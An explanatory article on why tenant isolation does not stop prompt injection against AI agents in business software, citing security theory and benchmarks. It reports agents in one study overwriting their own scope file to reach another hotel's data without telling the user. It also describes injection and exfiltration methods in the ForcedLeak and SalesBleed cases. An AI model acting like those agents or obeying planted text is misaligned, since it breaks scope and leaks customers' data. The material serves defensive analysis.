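# Tenant isolation and instruction integrity: why data boundaries do not stop prompt injection from third-party content

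## What does tenant isolation protect when an AI agent reads the data?

Tenant isolation keeps one customer of a shared software service from reaching another customer's data. A single help-desk, accounting or sales application often serves many organisations, each called a tenant. Software companies have been adding AI agents to these services. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can be used to look up a record, send a message or move money. The agent usually works inside the service's existing tenant boundary, which determines whose records it can read but not whether text in those records can change what it does. Much of that text comes from outsiders, such as the tenant's customers, suppliers, job applicants and anyone else who can send an email. An outsider who writes text to steer the agent is attempting prompt injection.

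### How a service keeps tenants apart

The most direct way to isolate tenants is to give each one its own database, which some heavily regulated industries require. Costs then grow with the number of tenants, so many services keep everyone's records in the same tables and add a column for a tenant identifier. If a programmer forgets to filter a new query by that column, it returns every tenant's rows without an error message. Logins don't prevent this. According to *Tenant isolation*, a design guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, a user can be authenticated and authorised and still reach another tenant's resources. AWS's *The isolation mindset* therefore recommends enforcing isolation through a shared mechanism instead of relying on individual developers.

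Row-level security is a mechanism of that kind, and it sits in the database itself. An administrator attaches a rule to a table. The database then tests each row against the rule before it applies the conditions in anyone's query, and it skips every row that fails. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a rule for a table of support tickets is short:

```sql
ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

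CREATE POLICY tenant_rows ON tickets
  USING (tenant_id = current_setting('app.current_tenant')::UUID);
```

The pattern follows AWS's *Row-level security recommendations*. A row is visible only if its tenant identifier matches that of the current session. The application sets the session's identifier when a request comes in, normally from the requester's login token. The same rule applies to writes, so nobody in one tenant's session can create a row with another tenant's identifier. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, if an administrator turns on row security without writing a rule, the table returns no rows, which is the safe way to fail. Superusers bypass these rules, and the table's owner normally does too, so an application that connects as either gets no protection.

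The rule compares two identifiers. It does not check the ticket's text or who wrote it.

An agent can reach data by routes other than a database query, and each route needs its own control. For example, tools that call other systems need credentials. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* describes a design in which the request to the server that hosts the tools includes the tenant's identity. The server uses that identity to obtain credentials that give access only to that tenant's resources.

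Document search needs a filter, because search engines rank by relevance, and relevance has nothing to do with ownership. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured how much this matters. They set up three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each, then ran 300 searches in which a user from one tenant looked for another's material. Without a filter, 98 to 100 percent of those searches returned at least one passage that the user had no right to see. They then added a second condition, so that a document *d* reaches user *u* for query *q* only if

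relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit,

where θ is the cut-off for relevance and *P* is the access policy. Leakage fell to zero, at a cost of about 19 milliseconds per search. It does matter where the filter sits. When the software searched everything first and removed other tenants' documents afterwards, nothing leaked, but other tenants' documents had taken up most of the places in the results. With 50,000 passages in the collection the search found almost none of the ones it should have. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend databases that apply the filter during the search.

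Many services let the caller put a tenant identifier in the request and then check that the caller is entitled to that tenant. This is harmless with an ordinary program, because its code fixes which tenant it names. But with an agent, the model fills in the identifier, and the model's output depends on everything it has read. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested this on a property-management system for hotels, using agents whose credentials covered more than one hotel. They gave each agent an ordinary-sounding business reason to look at a hotel other than the one it was working for. In 26 of 41 trials the agent requested the other hotel's figures, and the service supplied them all 26 times, because the credential covered both hotels and every check passed.

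The proposed remedy is to remove the identifier from the tool and take the tenant from the credential. In 56 trials of a tool without the identifier, no call for another hotel's data got through. But in 12 of those trials, an agent with command-line access got round the tool by tampering with its own scope, which the test setup kept in a plain file naming the hotel it was serving. Seven agents overwrote that file, five wrote a new one elsewhere on the disk, and none of the 12 told the user. A cryptographically signed credential stops both methods because the agent can't forge the signature.

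Their work also showed that isolation can fail without an agent, because a rule on one table does not constrain a second table that a query joins to it. In the hotel system, a booking at one hotel could point to a guest record that another hotel had created. In the worst-affected relationship between tables, 15.72 percent of rows crossed the tenant boundary this way, and a careless join would have exposed names and contact details. The rule therefore has to cover every table that holds tenants' data, as AWS also recommends.

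All of this is well-understood engineering, and if a service does it properly, an agent working for one tenant has no normal way to reach another tenant's data.

### How an agent turns text into action

A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The examples in OpenAI's *Function calling* include a tool that looks up a user's account details and one that issues a refund for a lost order. From there the process is a loop:

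1. The application sends the model its instructions, the list of tools and the user's request.
2. The model produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. If it is a tool call, the application's own code carries it out: it runs the query, sends the email, changes the record.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model.
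5. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer and no further call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code carries out each tool call, so developers can add a check before the call takes effect. Without a check, that code runs the tool the model selected with the arguments it supplied.

It chose them from one long sequence of text. By the second or third turn of the loop, that sequence contains the operator's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and any records returned by earlier calls. Developers can mark where each part begins and ends, but the marks are themselves part of the sequence. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine handles commands and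 data differently, so a programmer can pass it a value that it will never run as a command. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far.

Prompt injection is text that exploits this by making a model follow instructions that its user or operator did not give. OWASP, an industry body that catalogues software weaknesses, distinguishes in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* between direct injection, where the text is in what the user types, and indirect injection, where it arrives in material from elsewhere, such as a web page or a file. In David C's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the attack, and *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form,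 in which an attacker plants the text where a model is likely to retrieve it. For business software, the indirect form is harder to deal with because the attacker needs no account.

### A stranger's ticket

An online shop that sells kitchen equipment might rent its help desk from a software company that serves hundreds of other businesses, each a separate tenant. The shop's AI support agent can read tickets and customer accounts, reply to tickets, send email and issue refunds. In this example, the software company has implemented tenant isolation correctly. Every table has a row-level rule, the agent's tools use credentials that work only for the shop, search results are filtered by tenant, and the tenant's identity comes from a signed token.

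Someone with no login to any of this fills in the shop's public contact form. Most of the message is a complaint about a late parcel, but further down the sender instructs whatever software handles the ticket to look up a certain other customer, email that customer's details to an outside address, and refund the parcel order.

The next morning an employee asks the agent to work through the new tickets. The model may well ignore the stranger's instruction, but this varies by model. When Baig and colleagues planted an instruction in data that a tool returned, Gemini models followed it in 9 of 18 trials, while Claude and GPT models never did. If this model follows the stranger's instruction, the isolation checks go as follows.

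| Step | What the check compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contact form saves the ticket | The new row's tenant and the shop | Match |
| The employee signs in and starts the agent | The token's signature, then the tenant it names | Valid; the session belongs to the shop |
| The agent reads the new tickets | Each ticket's tenant and the session's tenant | Match |
| The agent looks up the other customer | The account's tenant and the session's tenant | Match |
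| The agent emails the details to the outside address | The mail credential's tenant and the session's tenant | Match |
| The agent refunds the order | The order's tenant and the session's tenant | Match |

Every check gave the correct answer. The ticket belongs to the shop because messages from the public are the shop's records, and a support agent needs to read them to do its job. The other customer's account, the mailbox and the order also belong to the shop. The outside address belongs to nobody in the system, but the tenant check on the email covers only the sender, not the recipient. None of the other businesses on the help desk lost anything. The shop and one of its customers were harmed because the customer's details went to a stranger.

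The controls in the table let the agent reach only the shop's data. They don't restrict whose words can direct it, so anyone who could find the contact form could direct the agent.

Tests of isolation sometimes use prompt injection as the attack, so a good result on the first question can be mistaken for a result on the second. Arceo and Narsing ran 90 injection attempts in which a user of one tenant tried to extract another tenant's documents. Without the search filter, 62 to 80 percent succeeded. With it, none did, and the model's behaviour could not have changed that, because the documents never reached the model. The result is strong, but the test counted only leakage between tenants. An injection that made an agent email its own tenant's documents to a stranger would have counted as a success for the defence. Baig and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work. They describe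 their design as a way to stop the model from choosing the tenant, and write that their findings "do not establish universal prevention of prompt injection".

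## Why is controlling access to data different from controlling instructions?

Computer security has treated these as separate problems since the 1970s, under the names confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality concerns who can learn information, while integrity concerns who can change it or influence something that depends on it. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) gives the example of a payroll system, where an employee who finds out the boss's salary breaches confidentiality and one who alters their own salary breaches integrity. The stranger's ticket at the kitchen shop breached both, because a customer's details leaked and the agent issued a refund that nobody at the shop had asked for.

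### Two rules that run in opposite directions

The US Air Force sponsored much of the early work because it wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) set out the best-known model of confidentiality. Every file has a security level, such as confidential, secret or top secret. Every running program also has a level, which can be no higher than the clearance of the person running it. A program may read only files at or below its own level, and may write only to files at or above it.

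The rule about writing stops a faulty or malicious program from reading a secret file and copying it into one that anybody can open. With both rules, information can only move upward, even if the program can't be trusted.

*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) gives the example of a military database of interstate transport routes. Almost everyone should be able to read it because many ordinary programs use it, but almost nobody should be able to change it because logistics programs would depend on it in a national emergency. No single security level achieves both. If the database has a low level, everyone can read it, but the least trusted programs can also write to it. A high level shuts out most readers and still lets every program below that level write to it.

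Biba solved this by adding a second label, the integrity level, based on how much damage sabotage could do. The strict version of the policy uses the same two rules with the inequalities reversed. In the table, *c* is a security level, *i* is an integrity level, *s* is a program and *o* is a file or record.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| *s* may read *o* only if | *c*(*o*) ≤ *c*(*s*) | *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*) |
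| *s* may write to *o* only if | *c*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*o*) | *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*) |
| Information can move | From low to high | From high to low |

The integrity rules also hold along a chain of programs, so text never ends up in a record more trusted than the one it came from, however many programs handle it. If a program *s* reads record *o*₁ and writes record *o*₂, the write rule gives *i*(*o*₂) ≤ *i*(*s*) and the read rule gives *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*₁), so *i*(*o*₂) ≤ *i*(*o*₁). If another program then reads *o*₂ and writes *o*₃, the same argument gives *i*(*o*₃) ≤ *i*(*o*₂). At a help desk, a stranger's words would stay untrusted even after one agent had summarised them and another had read the summary.

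A record's confidentiality and trust labels can differ completely. The shop's returns policy is public, but the agent should be able to rely on it. A stranger's ticket may contain a home address that the shop has to keep private, yet nobody at the shop vouches for anything in the ticket.

Tenant isolation also has a place in this theory. Sandhu describes a policy called isolated classes, in which information can flow within a class but never between classes:

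*A*ᵢ → *A*ᵢ for every *i*, and *A*ᵢ ↛ *A*ⱼ whenever *i* ≠ *j*.

Tenant isolation treats each tenant as a class and blocks information from flowing between classes in either direction, so it protects both confidentiality and integrity between tenants. But as Sandhu notes, no policy can prevent information from flowing within a class. The stranger's ticket and the shop's refunds are in the same class, so a tenant rule can't stop the ticket from influencing the refunds.

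A stricter confidentiality rule inside the shop would have stopped part of the attack. If customer accounts had a higher security level than outside email addresses, the agent could not have sent account details to those addresses, but the refund would still have gone through because it disclosed no data.

### What strict integrity costs

Biba distinguishes direct sabotage, like attacking someone with a knife, from indirect sabotage, like poisoning their food. Prompt injection is indirect. The stranger never touched the refund system, but left instructions where a trusted program would read them.

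Suppose the shop has two integrity levels, staff and public, and issuing a refund requires staff level. Under Biba's strict policy, an agent that can issue refunds can't read tickets from the public. A variant called the low-water mark policy lets the agent read them, but its level then falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read, so after one public ticket it can no longer issue refunds. Biba called this "rather disagreeable behavior" because a program can lock itself out of the files it needs until someone restarts it.

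Biba's ring policy is more permissive. It lets a program read anything without losing its integrity level, and restricts only what the program can change. The program therefore has to validate whatever it reads, and Biba expected someone to verify that it did. The shop's agent works much like this, but without the verification. It reads every ticket and keeps all its powers, so the only check on the text is the model's judgement.

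Enforcing strict integrity still stops agents from completing many legitimate tasks. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built an agent system that tracks both kinds of label as it runs, and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools. The system completed 53.0 percent of the tasks without the label checks and 29.0 percent with them. Most of the loss came from checks that stopped untrusted data from influencing important actions. Many legitimate tasks require that influence; for example, an agent needs details that the supplier wrote to pay a supplier's invoice.

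Invoices also show that integrity covers more than instructions. Girrens and Wang describe an invoice that lists an attacker's bank account. An agent could ignore every planted instruction, follow its user's plan exactly and still pay the attacker. Biba's rule would prevent this too, because it restricts any influence from untrusted text, not only commands.

### Noninterference

Rules about reading and writing data describe a mechanism. Rushby notes in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) that it is easy to build systems that obey an access-control policy as written but are obviously insecure. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had proposed noninterference, a definition that doesn't depend on a mechanism. One party is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can affect what the other later sees.

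Rushby presents this as a comparison between two runs of the same system. Let α be the full sequence of actions that everyone has performed. Make a copy of the sequence and delete every action by parties who should have no influence on an observer *v*. This is the "purged" sequence. Start the system from the same state both times, run it on each sequence, and then have *v* perform an action *a*. The system is secure if the output is always the same:

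test(α, *a*) = test(purge(α, *v*), *a*).

When the test is applied to tenant isolation, the observer is an employee of the shop, and the deleted actions are those of all the other tenants. A properly isolated help desk passes because the employee gets the same tickets and accounts whatever the other businesses did.

To test instruction integrity, we delete the stranger's message from the sequence and compare the agent's emails and refunds with and without it. This time the help desk fails, because only when the message is present does the agent send a customer's details to an outside address and issue a refund that costs the shop the price of an order.

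However, an honest complaint also fails this standard. A customer whose parcel never arrived should be able to influence whether the shop refunds the order, since that is one purpose of the contact form. Complete noninterference between the public and the refund system would make the help desk useless.

Much of Rushby's report concerns policies that allow influence only through a particular intermediary. The main example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. Plain text enters on one side and can reach the other only through the encryption unit or a bypass that carries the message headers. The shop could adopt a similar policy, in which a complaint can lead to a refund only through an employee who is supposed to read it and approve the payment. But the policy guarantees only that the influence passed through the employee, so an employee who approved every request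 without reading it would satisfy the policy. Rushby says that what the encryption device has to do is a separate problem, and the same is true of the employee.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of how someone without authority can cause an effect that requires it. It is a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold many customers time on shared computers.

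Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The operating system let the compiler write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

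The user never had permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, for a different purpose. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters", the user who runs it and the company that installed it, and has no way to keep their authority separate.

The obvious repairs did not work. Rejecting file names in other directories would have blocked users who had good reasons to send output there. Rejecting names in SYSX could have blocked users with legitimate access to it, and the directory hadn't existed when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler. Rejecting only the billing file's name would have left SYSX's other sensitive files exposed, along with any added later. The code had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to SYSX.

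Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler choose whose authority to use for each request, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file can't give the compiler one, even if they know the file's name.

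The shop's agent is in a similar position to the compiler. The stranger has none of the agent's permissions but gets the agent to use them by asking.

Capabilities would not solve the problem as neatly for an agent. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote the user's output, so they could attach the right authority to each. An agent's model reads the employee's request and the stranger's ticket as one sequence of text before it composes a tool call, and nothing in the call records which of them prompted it. This is part of why David C of the National Cyber Security Centre describes a language model as a confusable deputy. If the employee has given the agent a capability to refund any order, the stranger's text can still affect which order the agent refunds.

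A confused deputy can also break tenant isolation if its authority covers more than one tenant, as it did for the hotel agents that Baig and colleagues tested.

### Four combinations at the help desk

Since isolation and instruction integrity can each hold or fail, the shop's help desk can be in any of four situations.

| | Instruction integrity intact | Instruction integrity broken |
|---|---|---|
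| **Isolation intact** | The agent reads the stranger's ticket, replies about the late parcel and ignores the planted instruction. | The agent emails another of the shop's customers' details to the stranger and issues a refund. Other tenants lose nothing. |
| **Isolation broken** | An employee asks for the shop's open tickets and receives some that belong to another business. Nobody has attacked anything. | The stranger's ticket makes the agent look up and send out records belonging to other businesses on the help desk. |

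In 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, had an isolation failure that involved no prompt injection. On May 1 it released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside data and tools, so that customers could ask about their projects through products such as ChatGPT. The server had a bug, apparently from the first day, that could show one organisation's data to users in another. Asana found it on June 4, took the server offline and notified customers on June 16, according to UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes from the notice. The bug affected roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

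An editor's comment in SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) attributes the flaw to incomplete enforcement of access controls, which let users see the types of data they normally could, but from other customers. Asana said the exposure "was not a result of a hack", and UpGuard reports no indication that anyone exploited the bug or viewed the exposed data. Asana still asked customers to check what they had obtained from the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else.

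The bug could expose another organisation's data to a user whose legitimate request contained no hostile text, so resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. The fix was a change to the server's code.

Researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated the opposite failure the same month. Acting as an outsider, they submitted a support ticket containing malicious instructions to a system that used the MCP server of Atlassian, another maker of workplace software. According to Willison (2025), when an internal user invoked an AI action on the ticket, the instructions took effect with that user's privileges. The outsider could then obtain or alter internal data. The attack used access that the internal user already had, so it did not need a flaw in the boundary between tenants.

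If both properties fail at the shop, repairing only one leaves a serious problem. Better isolation would confine the stranger to the shop's own records, but the stranger could still leak customer details and obtain refunds. Better instruction integrity would stop the stranger, but employees would still accidentally receive other businesses' tickets.

### A test that measures both

Few experiments measure the two properties side by side. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, do so on a small scale. They start from noninterference, with an allowance for content that the agent is supposed to use. Each attack has a harmless twin with the same request and the same permitted content, and an agent is secure if the hostile text makes almost no difference to how often a forbidden output appears:

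|P(forbidden output | hostile text) − P(forbidden output | harmless text)| ≤ ε.

This resembles Rushby's comparison of two runs, with probabilities in place of fixed outputs. The benchmark applies it in three "games":

- In the instruction game, the user asks for a one-sentence summary of a document. The document contains an instruction to output a particular marker, and the attack succeeds if the marker appears in the response.
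- In the retrieval game, the user asks about one tenant, but the model also receives another tenant's document containing a secret marker, along with text telling it to reveal the marker. The attack succeeds if it does.
- In the tool game, the user permits one tool, such as creating a ticket. Text returned by a tool recommends a forbidden one, such as sending an external email. The attack succeeds if the model selects the forbidden tool.

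Alpay and Alpay ran eight instances of each of the three games, along with a matching harmless version of each instance, on two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. They tested each under six conditions, which they call defences, although one is a baseline with no defence. That makes 3 × 8 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 576 runs, half of them attacks. None of the 288 harmless runs produced a forbidden output, so the attack success rate equals the difference between the attack and harmless runs. Each rate below comes from 16 attack runs.

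| Defence | Instruction game | Retrieval game | Tool game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.938 |
| Boundary marks around untrusted text | 0.062 | 0.562 | 0.688 |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 0.000 | 0.125 | 0.000 |
| Tenant filter | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Tool restriction | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.000 |
| Combination of the above | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The tenant filter removed the other tenant's material before the model saw it, and leakage fell from 0.188 to zero. With the same filter in the tool game, the models selected the forbidden tool every time. Restricting the tools reduced forbidden selections from 0.938 to zero but left leakage at 0.188. Each control fixed only the problem it was meant for, as one would expect if confidentiality and integrity are separate properties.

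The increase from 0.938 to 1.000 under the tenant filter means little, because it is a difference of one run out of 16. The filter had no effect on the hostile text in that game.

Averaging attack success across the three games would hide this pattern. The tenant filter reduces the average from 0.375 to 0.333, which makes it look like a weak defence against everything, although it completely stops one attack and does nothing to stop another. Tool restriction reduces the average to 0.062, and a buyer who saw only that number might not realise that the leak between tenants was as bad as before. Alpay and Alpay therefore report leakage and forbidden actions separately.

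Boundary marks reduced forbidden tool selections from 15 runs to 11 but raised leaks from 3 to 9. The marks labeled the untrusted text but left all of it where the models could read and repeat it.

The experiment is weak evidence about real agents. The models have 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models commercial agents usually use, and they ran with reasoning mode off and a limit of 64 tokens per response. Alpay and Alpay also counted only exact matches, so a model that paraphrased the other tenant's secret would have passed.

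The zeros for the tenant filter and tool restriction also follow largely from the design. Both controls deleted the forbidden marker from the text, so a model could fail only by inventing the same marker itself. Tool restriction removed the forbidden tool's name from the text the model read, whereas a real service would normally withhold the tool or refuse the call. The difference between the two columns therefore illustrates the theory clearly but is only a modest test of it.

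In the instruction game, neither model ever produced the marker, even with no defence, so no defence could improve on the baseline. The evidence about instruction integrity therefore comes entirely from the tool game, where the models only named a tool and no software carried out the call.

Alpay and Alpay's analysis does cover that last step. Let *q* be the share of attacks in which the forbidden text still reaches the model, *p* the chance that the model then proposes the forbidden action, and δ the chance that it does so without having seen the text. If a final check misses a share *r* of forbidden proposals, then

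risk of a forbidden action ≤ *r*(*qp* + (1 − *q*)δ).

In the tool game with no defence, *q* is 1 and *p* is 0.938. A final check that missed one forbidden call in a hundred would reduce the risk to under 1 percent, even if the model nearly always did what the hostile text recommended. The experiment did not include such a check.

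## How do outsiders' instructions get into a tenant's own records?

Most businesses want strangers to write to them. A shop publishes a contact form to receive questions and complaints, and a sales team publishes one to find buyers. The software saves each message as the business's own data, and an agent may read it later during ordinary work. An attacker can therefore put text in front of that agent by submitting the form, without breaking into anything.

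### The ordinary routes

| Route | Who can write the text | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | Anyone who visits the website | A sales or contact record |
| Support ticket | A customer, or someone posing as one | The ticket's description and comments |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | A mailbox, and often a ticket as well |
| Invoice | A supplier | The accounting system |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who can invite an employee | The employee's calendar |
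| Shared document | A client, partner or job applicant | A shared folder and its search index |
| Payment reference | Anyone who sends the business money | The bank statement and the accounts |

Researchers have made agents follow planted text from several of these places. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a series of such attacks that the company Zenity presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. Manipulated tickets in Jira, a software project tracker, made the coding assistant Cursor reveal API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another. Invisible text in documents made ChatGPT send data out. In a 2025 demonstration against Supabase, a database service, the planted text was in a support ticket.

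In another of Zenity's attacks, crafted entries in a customer database made Salesforce's Einstein assistant alter that database, redirecting customer contacts to domains the attacker controlled. No data has to leave during the attack, because the business will later send its own messages to those domains.

Attackers can also put instructions in calendar invitations. In March 2026 Zenity disclosed a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026), the attack began when the user asked the agent to do a routine task, such as accepting the attacker's invitation. The agent then read files on the user's computer and sent them to the attacker, while giving the user the answer they expected. Perplexity fixed the flaw before Zenity disclosed it.

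Email is perhaps the easiest route, since the attacker needs only an address. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* covers three flaws that researchers at Cato disclosed in 2026 under the name ReLeak. The attack began with a harmless-looking email containing a hidden instruction, which took effect when the recipient asked Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to manage their inbox. Copilot, which has a defence against this kind of attack, rejected one version of the instruction but let another through.

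Payment references are short, but the sender chooses the words and the bank delivers them with the money. An attack through an invoice may not need an instruction, as Girrens and Wang's example of the attacker's bank account showed.

### One record, several authors

Suppose the kitchen shop's help desk has saved the stranger's ticket, an employee has looked at it, and the agent has summarised it. The record might then look like this:

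| Field | Content | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | The kitchen shop | The help-desk software |
| Sender's name | Whatever the stranger typed | The stranger |
| Message | A complaint and a planted instruction | The stranger |
| Priority | High | An employee |
| Order value | A figure from the shop's accounts | The help-desk software |
| Summary | Two sentences about a late parcel | The agent, working from the stranger's message |

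The row-level rule checks only the first field. The shop owns the rest of the record too, even if someone else wrote it.

Many databases also have a "created by" field, but it may not show who wrote the text. People don't log in to submit a public form, so the software may enter the name of the account that saved the row. The field also names one creator for the whole record, even when different people wrote different parts of it. If an employee pastes the stranger's paragraph into an internal note, the database will show the employee as the note's author.

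Text stored in a record can reach an agent days after it was submitted. The stranger might submit the form on a Monday, when no agent is reading it. On Thursday an employee asks for a summary of the week's tickets, and the agent reads the instruction in a session that has the employee's permissions. The employee hasn't been careless, because asking about new tickets is part of the job.

Waiting also gives the attacker more than one attempt. If an agent follows a planted instruction with probability *p* each time it reads the record, and the readings are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* readings is

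1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 5 percent and the model reads the record 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 64 percent. The readings are not fully independent, since a model that ignores a text once will often ignore it again. But employees word their requests differently, and the stranger can submit the form again with different text. The success rate per attempt can therefore understate the danger of a record that stays in the database for months.

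### ForcedLeak

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores records of a business's customers, prospects and deals. Its platform for building agents is called Agentforce. A standard feature called Web-to-Lead takes what visitors type into a form on the business's website and saves it as a "lead", a record of a possible customer.

Noma Security, an AI security company, found a way to steal CRM data through this form. It reported the flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, to Salesforce on July 28, 2025 and published it on September 25. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10 and notes that it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

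The attacker wrote the instruction in the form's description field. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) puts that field's limit at about 42,000 characters, far more than a sales enquiry needs. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* notes that the text could then remain inactive until an employee made a routine request about the lead. The agent read the instruction with the rest of the record and used its ordinary CRM access to collect the data the attacker wanted.

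The agent's answer included an image whose web address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the CRM data. Software that displays an answer normally fetches its images automatically. Requesting this image's address sent the data to the attacker's server without the employee having to click on anything.

Salesforce had a defence against this, a list of addresses from which its pages could load content. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Requests to Noma's server then counted as requests to an approved address.

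The agent's CRM query returned records of the company that owned the form, employed the person asking and ran the agent. The server that received those records was outside Salesforce and belonged to no tenant. If Salesforce's tenant isolation had failed during the query, the agent might have received another company's customer records.

Salesforce re-secured the expired domain and, from September 8, enforced Trusted URLs, a list of addresses to which Agentforce may send output. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* names these two changes as the fix. The company's statement, which Salesforce Ben printed, also covers only where output goes, referring to patches that "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs".

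### SalesBleed

Less than nine months later, on June 1, 2026, Zenity told Salesforce that it had extracted data from Agentforce through the same form. Zenity published the findings on September 24 as SalesBleed. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* lists two reports, one on data theft through Web-to-Lead and one on phishing through Slack.

As in ForcedLeak, a stranger put an instruction in a lead, and an employee later asked Agentforce to process the lead. The General CRM subagent, which handled the request, had a tool for querying records. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that in Zenity's test environment the subagent could read the accounts table as well as the leads table. A stranger who could only add a row to one table could therefore obtain data from another. Zenity took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Its report, quoted in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce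 Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026), adds that the injection "could have asked for anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach".

Accounts of the attack differ on whose permissions it used. 三村 says they were the agent's, while Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, writes that the agent stayed within what the employee could see. In both accounts, the permissions were legitimate, and the attacker didn't have to steal or forge a login.

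To get the data out, Zenity had to bypass Trusted URLs, the control that Salesforce had begun to enforce after ForcedLeak. The check parsed certain kinds of address incorrectly and let them through, so Zenity could again use an image that loaded automatically. Poireault describes the method as based on DNS, the system that translates the name in a web address into a number computers can use. Looking up a name can be enough to pass data to whoever runs the server for that name, even if no image ever appears. This may explain why, in Antipov's account, Agentforce could show the employee a message that security policy had blocked the content when the request carrying the data had already been sent.

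Data could also leave through Slack's link previews. When a message contains a link, Slack visits the address to build a preview, so data written into the link leaves as soon as the message appears. *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described the same route in July 2025, eleven months before Zenity's report to Salesforce. In that case, the data left through a Slack connector that Anthropic had made and no longer supported.

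The phishing attack needed no stolen data. Agentforce could reply to a Slack conversation without asking the employee first, and the message didn't show clearly who had started it. A lead submitted by a stranger could make the company's agent post a fraudulent message to staff, who had good reason to trust it. In the terms of the previous section, this is a failure of integrity, not confidentiality. The harm comes from what the agent said, so a control that looks for stolen data would not detect it.

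SalesBleed crossed no tenant boundary, because the attack involved only one customer of Salesforce and Slack. The step from leads to accounts was between two tables of that company's data. The step from Salesforce to Slack was between two products, but the company had connected its own agent to its own Slack workspace.

Published accounts give different dates for the fix. Poireault writes that Salesforce fully fixed the address check on August 18, which "remediated the issues". Antipov and 三村 write that Zenity confirmed that fix on August 19 and the last one on September 21. Zenity probably confirmed the address fix a day after Salesforce made it. Poireault's account ends earlier because it covers only the data theft. For Slack, Zenity confirmed on August 20 that messages showed who had started them, and by September 21 that sensitive actions there required the user's approval by default.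 Data therefore stopped leaving by these routes about eleven weeks after Zenity's report, and the full set of repairs took sixteen weeks.

### What Salesforce repaired

| Step in the attack | Fix after ForcedLeak | Fix after SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger puts an instruction in the form | No reported change | No reported change |
| The agent reads it with the employee's request | No reported change | No reported change |
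| The agent queries customer data | No reported change | No reported change |
| Data leaves through an image or link | Trusted addresses enforced, expired domain secured | Faulty address check corrected |
| The agent posts in Slack | Not part of the attack | Sender shown, user's approval required |

Both times, Salesforce mainly closed the outbound channel. It may also have made changes it didn't announce, such as training or filters that make the agent less likely to follow injected instructions. But the announced fixes still let outsiders' text into a tenant's records, and Salesforce could hardly have prevented that, because Web-to-Lead exists to collect text from strangers.

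There is a good case for starting with limits on where an agent can send data. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. A working block on outgoing addresses protects the data even when the model obeys the attacker.

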